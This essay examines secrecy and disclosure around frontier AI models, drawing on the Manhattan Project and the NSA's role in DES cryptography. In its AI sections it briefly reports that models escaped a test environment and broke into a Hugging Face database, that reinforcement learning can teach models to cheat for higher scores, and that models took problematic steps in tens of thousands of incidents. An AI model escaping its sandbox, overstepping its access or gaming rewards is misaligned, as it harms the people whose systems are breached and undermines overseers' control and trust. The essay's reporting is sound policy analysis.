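# Secrecy and the flow of technical information in frontier AI development: scientists, the military and government advisers

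## Who knows what about a new AI system, and the rules on telling

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company's researchers train and test a new model, and often put it to work, before anyone else can use it. They are the first to learn what it can do, and for a while they may be the only ones who know. The people who have to judge the danger, such as officials, legislators and scientists elsewhere, mostly work outside the company and depend on what it tells them. Contracts, security rules and disclosure laws govern what information is shared. Much of this regime is older than modern AI, and nuclear physicists and cryptographers quarrelled with their governments over similar rules in the last century.

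By November 2026, insiders at AI companies knew much more than outsiders about the newest models, at least by their own account. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills reported that more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for the companies' own use instead of releasing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills's insider sources are anonymous and outsiders can hardly check their claims, but a little of the evidence is public. One of Anthropic's mathematicians has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released.

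This private use is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system still in development, an internally deployed system is already doing useful work, such as writing the company's code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why outsiders find this use so hard to see. When a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. A model in internal use produces no such public evidence, and it often runs with fewer safeguards, sometimes in a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. A regulator needs information to decide where to look, but has to look to get that information. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants,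 where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols go to the regulator before testing starts.

AI systems can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI models without guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared such accidents to a plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

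### Five kinds of information

"Telling people about a model" can mean very different things, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

**Weights and code.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A thief who copies them gets the model's whole capability at once and can remove its safeguards. Transformer describes an insider threat in which an employee passes the weights to a foreign government. Few people need the weights themselves. The company's engineers do, and outside testers sometimes do, for instance to find out how the model behaves after someone has trained its refusals away. For most other purposes, querying the model is enough. Some developers publish their weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish those of their leading models.

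**Training methods.** Training methods include the data, the amount of computing power and the techniques used. Companies withhold them mainly because a rival could copy them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 14 companies on what they disclose, found that they were least open about training data, as in its 2023 and 2024 editions. On computing power, only IBM and Writer scored above 50%, and the companies with the most compute-intensive models were especially closed. University scientists need this information to reproduce results. Evaluators need it too, since a high test score means little if the model saw the questions in training. The information also matters for safety. Mills describes how reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can teach it to cheat for a higher score, so someone trying to explain a model's cheating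 would want to know what it was rewarded for.

**Test results on capability** show, for example, whether a model can break into a bank or help a novice make a pathogen. From a positive result, thieves learn what is worth stealing and rivals learn what is possible, and publishing the questions spoils the test. But without the results, officials cannot judge whether a release is safe, and customers cannot judge what protection to ask for. Developers usually report a selection in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They normally publish the card when they release the model, so models used only inside the company usually have none. Stix and colleagues therefore propose preparing a card before internal use begins and sharing it only with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.

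**Failures and incidents.** *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public. The number may sound worse than it is, because some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, most episodes had caused no known harm outside, and companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a rate of one or two per cent yields thousands of incidents. This is a reason to publish rates and circumstances along with the totals. A company may have good reasons to wait, such as an unfinished investigation or an escape route that others could copy, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. Victims need to know quickly, and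 so do other developers whose models may fail in the same way.

**Actual uses.** Knowing a model's abilities is not enough to know what its owner or customers do with it. OpenAI has a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, but Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) points out that it is unclear how the department uses the models. Armed forces conceal uses to protect operations, and companies conceal them to protect customers and their own research plans. Legislators and courts need to know the uses because many legal limits, such as those on surveillance, apply to what people do with a tool. The developer may not know the uses either, if a military customer does not disclose them.

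### The groups

*Company researchers* know the most, but compartmentalization, the practice of giving each person only what their own task requires, can leave a safety researcher unaware of what a colleague has found. *University scientists* are trained to find errors and habitually publish them, and they usually work from the public model and the system card. *Outside evaluators* see a model before release if the developer lets them, and that permission can lapse. They include private organisations such as Apollo Research, where most of Stix's co-authors work, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,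 but ITPro could not get confirmation from either company.

*Military and intelligence officers* buy the models and also have to defend against other people's. *Officials and their advisers* write the policy. The two groups overlap. In June 2026, for example, an executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing frontier models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

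*Legislators and courts* can compel testimony and documents, but they have to know roughly what to ask for. More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus by the end of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to assess AI incidents for Congress by drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Such contacts give weaker access to information than a right to see the records would. *The public* is the last to learn, mostly from company announcements and the press. It also lost an official source of findings in January 2025, when the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, according to Mother Jones.

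### The rules that restrict or force disclosure

Companies ordinarily protect technical information through trade secret law and contracts. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that talks freely loses the protection. A non-disclosure agreement bars the signer from passing on certain information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars criticism. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and the company backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use his case to show a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried Kokotajlo were not illegal. A federal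 bill would also protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how much disclosure could damage national security. The government had to own, produce or control the information, which also had to fall within a listed category, such as scientific matters relating to national security or the vulnerabilities of systems. A government agency's tests of a model can therefore be classified, but a company's private tests of the same model are not classified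 merely because the results are alarming. The order forbade classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. A separate order, *Access to Classified Information*, requires anyone who reads classified material to have a favourable background investigation, a demonstrated need to know and a signed non-disclosure agreement. A researcher without clearance could be barred from seeing the government's assessment of a model she helped to build.

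Export controls apply to conversations as well as goods. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. SLAC, a national laboratory in California, advises in *Deemed Export* that reading a plan or having a spoken exchange can count as a release. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so restrictions by nationality can divide a team. In 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly told Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from two of its models. The order was unworkable partly because non-US citizens were working on those models, according to a column in Business Standard, *AI export curbs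 blur the line between security and mercantilism*.

Other laws require disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The Department of Commerce's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions* lists them, and two matter most here. They cover properly classified national security information and confidential commercial information, including trade secrets, that the government has obtained from outside. CAISI, which is part of the department, might therefore withhold a developer's test report as a trade secret and its own analysis of that report as classified information. FOIA does not cover documents that never leave the company.

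The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires openness and balance when the executive branch takes advice from panels with outside members. These panels must generally announce their meetings and admit the public, but they can close a session for certain listed reasons, such as to discuss classified information. The act generally does not cover advice that an official collects from individuals one by one.

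Statutory reporting is the most direct way to learn what a company knows, because the company must disclose information that nobody has thought to request. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report certain incidents and summarise the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries omit the underlying test data and that nobody independent verifies them.

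### An example: a model that finds unknown software flaws

Suppose a model can find flaws in widely used programs that the programs' makers do not know about. This case is realistic. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos models only to approved partners, partly over security concerns, and that in July 2026 the White House announced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for security problems that AI discovers. Each group needs different information. The makers of the flawed programs also need to be told, because only they can repair them.

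| Group | What it needs to know | Harm that telling it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | How the model finds flaws, and whether it exploits them unasked | An insider sells a flaw or steals the weights |
| Makers of the flawed software | The exact flaw and how to reproduce it | A leak before the repair gives attackers a working method |
| University scientists | Test design, error rates, enough of the method to repeat the result | Publication helps others build the same capability |
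| Outside evaluators | Access to the model, including a version without safeguards | Each extra point of access is one more for a thief to attack |
| Military and intelligence officers | Which systems, their own and foreign, the model can enter | They keep a flaw open for their own use and leave everyone else exposed |
| Officials and advisers | How strong the capability is, who has it, how soon rivals will | Advisers with business interests gain an unfair advantage |
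| Legislators and courts | What went wrong, and whether companies and agencies obeyed the law | Technical detail enters a public record |
| The public | Which updates to install, and who answers for damage | Too much detail before a repair guides attackers |

Hardly anyone except the software's maker needs to know the exact flaw, at least at first, and there is little reason to hide it once users have installed the repair. But the model's general ability remains after each repair, and it is what officials and legislators most need to understand. Under the 2009 classification order, officials normally had to mark information for declassification after ten years if they could not name an earlier date. That is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed.

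### Two opposed reasons

Two arguments recur in nearly every dispute of this kind. The first is that disclosure can help attackers and rivals, and cannot be undone. The second is that secrecy excludes people who would have caught a mistake or an abuse, and leaves the judgement to those who would gain most if it were favourable. The Obama administration included both in the preamble to its order, and called the protection of critical information and open government "equally important priorities".

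The reasons for openness and for secrecy can also conflict within a single policy. In 2026 the White House discussed a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of new models with the leading companies but did not plan to publish the details. A column in Semafor agreed with critics that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy here does little for confidence in the government's judgement. But it also argued that early knowledge of a model's offensive cyber abilities could be strategically valuable to the government, and that one would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

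Stix and colleagues try to satisfy both arguments by recommending targeted disclosure to a small, cleared group. Whether this works depends a good deal on who picks the group and whether its members may object in public when they think the company or the government is wrong.

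## The atomic bomb: scientists, officers and politicians, 1939 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, run by the Army from 1942, that built the first atomic bombs. Writers on AI secrecy probably cite it more than any other case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, was already studying it in 2014 for lessons about averting a predicted danger. For that study, Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, questioned a historian of nuclear secrecy. People who want governments to lock down today's AI laboratories also cite the project. But a handful of physicists with no official position made the first attempt at nuclear secrecy, three years before the Army took over.

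### Szilard's campaign

Around the start of 1939, physicists learned that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933 and feared what it could do. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share results in this area only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used private letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

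Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. His letter, preserved in the Joliot and Szilard correspondence, raised the idea of withholding publication and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. After several weeks without a cable, the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

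Columbia had the same result by then. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a fairly practical scheme. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts, and thought the matter was already public, but he still drafted a letter asking his institute to cooperate.

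Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group risked losing the credit, and with it the money for work on nuclear power, to someone who broke the pact. As far as the French knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were behind the plan. They also doubted that copies of papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, and a mistaken American press release had suggested that their discovery was already public. Joliot also thought the bomb was a long way off, and he was right about the kind physicists then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, mentions only the publication of one letter as the apparent reason for his refusal.

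On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Only Paris and Columbia had been doing this kind of experiment, so a pact between them might have delayed the news, though nobody can tell for how long.

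### The journals go quiet

American physicists began withholding papers in 1940. A government committee on uranium, which Szilard had helped create, left the decision to them. The most valuable secret was a measurement by Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. This made carbon a suitable moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. German scientists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence in this history for withholding a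 result, although the benefit depended on the German scientists' mistake.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium, a new element that would later fuel one of the bombs. They had not connected their work with fission. The publication drew protests, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Authors could expect their withheld papers to be published later under the original date. In April 1946 the *Physical Review* printed many of them, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024).

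Outsiders could tell that papers were being withheld. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and added that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

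The effect of Flerov's letter to Stalin is doubtful, although writers on secrecy like the story. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, and the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it. Moscow had better information by then. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb recounts that a British government report, which judged a bomb feasible, reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Open papers had helped earlier. Maslov (1941), a letter sent to the defence commissar that February, argued for military work on uranium largely from research published abroad. Two other Soviet physicists used a paper by Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of fissile material.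 Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

### Groves's rules, and an exception

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. The government's weapons research committee had already adopted compartmentalization from the Army and Navy in 1940, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Groves extended it to a huge industrial programme. He wrote in his memoir that each member of the project understood his own part, "that, and nothing more", as quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025).

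Further rules kept the parts separate. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without General Groves's permission. Fences and guards protected the installations, and censors read the mail. Groves also wanted nothing in print that disclosed vital information or even drew attention to the project. According to Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information* (2025), he worried most about publications that an enemy agent, or a reader who knew the science, might see. Shapin points out that thousands of ordinary workers had no idea what they were making, but the most important people whose knowledge the Army restricted were elite scientists.

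Keeping workers ignorant of what they were handling could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist on the project, recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that a colleague visiting the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found workers storing material in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The workers did not know that the material could explode, or that water increased the risk. The Army did not want to tell them, but gave in when Feynman's laboratory said it could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless they knew.

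That laboratory was Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on a weekly colloquium at which scientists from different groups discussed each other's problems. The need for such exchange became clear in 1944. The simplest bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another, but plutonium from a reactor fissions by itself too readily for this to work. The laboratory had to use implosion instead, squeezing a plutonium core evenly from all sides with explosives, which required theorists, metallurgists and explosives experts to work closely together. Groves accepted open discussion among the senior scientists at Los Alamos, but for everyone else the rule remained "Stick to your knitting!" The exception is consistent with *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), which portrays him as regarding the scientists' work as one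 component among many.

### What politicians knew

Groves also wanted to keep the project secret from Congress. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on Alex Wellerstein's 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, he feared that Congress would notice the enormous budget and cut it off, or investigate the project's leaders after the war.

The project cost about $2 billion. The War Department hid most of this in general Army appropriations, under vague headings such as "Expediting Production", so that members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. By early 1944 the sums were too large to hide without help. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, went with the Army's chief of staff and the government's chief science organiser, Vannevar Bush, to tell the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the House leaders of both parties about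 the project. In June they told four senators. The leaders agreed to get the money through without questions from their colleagues.

Senator Harry Truman was not among the four, although he led the Senate committee that investigated waste in military spending. In June 1943 his staff were asking about a vast building site at Hanford, Washington, where the Army planned to make plutonium. Stimson telephoned Truman to say that he himself was one of only two or three people who knew all about it, and Truman called off the inquiry. In a private letter that July, Truman wrote that the site was for "a secret weapon that will be a wonder", so he had heard the gist but had no facts with which to judge the spending. He tried again in 1944, and Stimson refused again. Groves later told an interviewer for Voices of the Manhattan Project that, as far as he knew, Truman had known nothing until he became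 president, but the 1943 letter shows that this is not quite right.

Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that just before the bomb was used, it was an "open secret" among politicians and journalists in Washington that the Army was working on an atomic weapon. A legislator could hear the rumour and still have no way to ask whether the project was safe or what the Army meant to do with the weapon.

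Even the people at the top got little detail. Groves told the Nuclear Museum that Bush saw President Roosevelt, while he himself dealt with Stimson. In another interview for the museum, he recalled seeing no reason to report that a crucial part of the uranium plant was not working. He added that a man in his superior's position should not have let him go "freewheeling".

Truman became vice president in January 1945, and still nobody briefed him. Roosevelt died on 12 April. That evening Stimson mentioned an immense project to Truman, and on 25 April Stimson and Groves gave him a full account of the programme, which was by then nearly three years old. In his memorandum for the meeting, Stimson predicted that "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" would probably be ready within four months.

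### How advice travelled

In May Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb and on what should follow it. The physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton formed its Scientific Panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Most of the project's scientists could reach the committee only through their superiors. Szilard tried to go around his. At the end of May he visited James Byrnes, the president's representative on the committee, with a memorandum on the danger of an arms race. Byrnes was unmoved. Szilard published the memorandum after the war. At the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked, a committee under the physicist James Franck then wrote a report, dated 11 June. Its members called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant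 of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They argued that secrecy would preserve the American lead for a few years at most, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic facts. A surprise attack would therefore bring only a short advantage, and it would damage the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first.

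Franck took the report to Washington, but Stimson was unavailable, so he left it with Stimson's office. Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work and also sat on the Scientific Panel, attached a note pointing out that the report did not account for the lives the bomb might save. The question of a demonstration went to the panel, and on 16 June its four physicists answered that they could propose none likely to end the war. They added that they had no special competence in political and military problems. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". Compartmentalization had left the officials who knew about Japan dependent on physicists who did not, and neither group could consult anyone outside. The panel may still have been right that a demonstration would fail. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition to the president.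 It went up through Groves, and Truman apparently never saw it.

The Interim Committee eventually supported one step towards openness, advising Truman to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Holloway doubts that a franker talk would have stopped Stalin from building his own bomb, but thinks the bomb might then have done less lasting harm to relations between the two countries.

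### What the spies took

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came to Los Alamos in 1944 as a theoretical physicist. He told Moscow about the problem with plutonium and in June 1945 supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, independently passed on the design, so Soviet scientists could check one source against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American implosion bomb.

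Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, but they delivered some 10,000 pages. Security officers ran more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014) but "caught not one spy at Los Alamos" (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Fuchs confessed only in 1950, after decrypted Soviet cables had exposed him. The colloquium let scientists hear about work outside their own group, but Fuchs worked on implosion himself, so strict compartmentalization would not have kept him from that subject. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the spies' success to hostility between the FBI and Army intelligence, which divided the job of catching spies, and to the project's need for talented people, which was too great for it to be choosy. Efforts to keep the project from politicians may also have drawn attention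 away from Soviet spying.

It is uncertain how much the theft mattered. Holloway's best estimate is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether it saved any time, since Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything, but he grants that it spared them much uncertainty. Checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so a gain of two or three years seems plausible. But Holloway also reports, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, that Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb described an American design that did not work, and that Soviet scientists pursued it in vain until 1954.

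### Publishing the outline, locking up the rest

On 11 August 1945, five days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the US government released a technical history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves supported publication. One reason for publishing it was that voters ought to know about such a weapon. Officials also thought that the Soviets could easily discover most of its contents, and Groves wanted to make clear what the project's tens of thousands of former employees could and could not discuss. Otherwise, he warned, leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". Wellerstein writes on Restricted Data that concern for secrecy shaped every aspect of the report, including its title.

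Groves thought the real secrets were the most advanced technical details. His critics objected that a general outline saves a rival time by showing which methods are worth trying. Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a checklist and a primer, and material from spies filled some of its gaps.

Congress then made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first version of the bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information. While Congress debated it, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union, and the final act used the word "control" instead. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material for power, until the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission decided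 that publication was safe. Unlike ordinary classification, the category also covered information that the government did not own, produce or control, so a physicist's own idea could be secret from the moment she had it, which lawyers call "born secret". Passing on such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The law also excluded the British, who had helped to build the bomb.

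But the same act also set up a joint committee of both houses of Congress, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". This gave a few legislators a legal right to nuclear secrets, which Congress had lacked during the war, though they could not share most of what they learned with voters. The secrecy itself lasted, and Wellerstein's advice to other sciences is that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".

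### How far the comparison with AI holds

The bomb and the most advanced AI models come from different kinds of organisation. From 1942 the US government paid for the bomb, owned it and was its only customer, so it could order secrecy. AI companies must sell their products, and rivals learn what is possible from a public model long before they learn it from theft. Roosevelt and Stimson could also have demanded any fact from Groves, though they seldom did, whereas officials today mostly depend on what the AI companies choose to tell them.

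Besides secrecy, the Americans relied on control of uranium. A state with a stolen design still needed fissile material, and by 1951 the Soviet programme employed over 600,000 people, many of them in mining and prospecting. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The control failed because the Soviets found other deposits, and because the stolen plutonium design meant they didn't have to enrich uranium for their first bomb. AI also depends on something scarce, the advanced chips used to train large models. But a model's weights are more like a finished bomb than a blueprint, since a thief needs only enough chips to run the model. The case for keeping weights secret is therefore stronger than the case for keeping bomb designs secret was.

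The case is weaker for training methods. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (about 2021) argues that if progress comes mostly from larger models and more computing power, stolen ideas will matter less, though engineering detail may still help a rival. The author also expects money to motivate spies in private companies more than it did in the Manhattan Project, where most spied out of conviction. Background checks could catch some of them but could also do harm. The essay cites Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported during the Cold War over unproven allegations of spying, and who then built missiles for China.

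## Cryptography: the NSA, IBM and university researchers, 1970 to 1998

The US government had long had cryptology, the science of making and breaking codes, almost to itself, but the field had no counterpart to the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman set up in 1952 with a top secret memorandum, breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), no NSA director appeared before a congressional committee in public until 1975. By then banks and computer companies wanted codes of their own, and university researchers were starting to work on problems the agency had studied in secret for years.

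### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the wire, copy the message that authorises a withdrawal, and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM offered the resulting cipher to the National Bureau of Standards, which wanted one method for protecting all the government's unclassified computer data. The bureau consulted the NSA, judged IBM's entry the best, and in 1977 adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

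*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), by one of the cipher's designers, explains how DES works. DES cuts a message into 64-bit blocks and scrambles each block in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the block with part of a secret key and passes the result through eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, each replacing six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, and a purely linear cipher would be trivial to break. The key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

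The bureau published the whole procedure, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had tampered with them to create a "trapdoor" that only the agency could use. They also suspected that the NSA had made IBM shorten the key so that someone with enough money could try every key.

The bureau held two workshops on these worries. At the first, in August 1976, its officials said that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try all the keys. Most participants thought that a special machine, costing $10 million to $12 million to build, could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Participants at the second workshop, in September 1977, concluded that the algorithm was sound, but some complained that they could not assess it fully without the design criteria. IBM replied that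 the NSA's tests had found something sensitive and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) is a four-page public summary of a classified study. The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES, but had "indirectly assisted" with its substitution tables and "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". The overwhelming majority of the scientists consulted expected DES to be safe enough for at least five to ten years.

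Readers had to take this on trust because the full study stayed secret. They could work out the number of possible keys but not why the NSA had wanted fewer. A group at Stanford University worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables. But the rules alone did not establish whether a regularity in a table was a safeguard or a deliberate weakness.

### The attack that IBM already knew

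Between 1988 and 1991 academic cryptographers, chiefly Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, developed a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. DES combines message bits *a* with key bits *k* by an operation written ⊕, for which (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. The key therefore cancels out when he compares the two messages, so he knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. If the table often turns that difference into one particular output difference, he can predict a likely trail of differences through the later rounds. He can deduce bits of the key from the few pairs that follow the whole trail.

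DES was well protected against this attack because the IBM team had known of it by 1974, as Coppersmith disclosed in 1994. The team called it the "T attack" and designed the tables to resist it. For any given input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs to a table, and the team allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. Each table on the trail therefore reduces the attacker's chances by a factor of at least four, and other design rules forced every trail to pass through many tables.

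The attacker's best trail passes through three tables in every second round, and a pair of messages has about a 1 in 234 chance of following it through each of those rounds. The attacker has to predict twelve rounds, six of which carry this chance, so a pair follows the whole trail about once in 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, attempts. Biham and Shamir estimated that their attack needed the same number of chosen messages. That is far fewer than the number of keys, but the victim's machine would have to encrypt every message, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

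Coppersmith was defending his own work and admitted to having strong opinions about it. But anyone could now test the published tables against his rules, and his account fits the Senate committee's finding that there had been no tampering. He writes that the team kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the technique works against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American lead over other countries.

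That silence probably harmed people designing civilian ciphers elsewhere. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL. Researchers broke one version in 1988 with some of the same ideas, and a newer version in 1990 with the full method. The secret review of DES also had gaps. Mitsuru Matsui later found another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team's criteria did not include the rule that would have helped most against it. He still thought trying every key was easier than using Matsui's attack.

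In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a private civil liberties organisation, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine had searched about a quarter of the possible keys. The critics had been right about the key, although they had been wrong about the tables. The scientists whom the Senate committee consulted had vouched for DES for at least five to ten years, and it had lasted 21. But in the 1970s the public had received much the same assurance about the key as about the tables, and had no reliable way to tell which assurance to believe.

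### A letter, two secrecy orders and a grant

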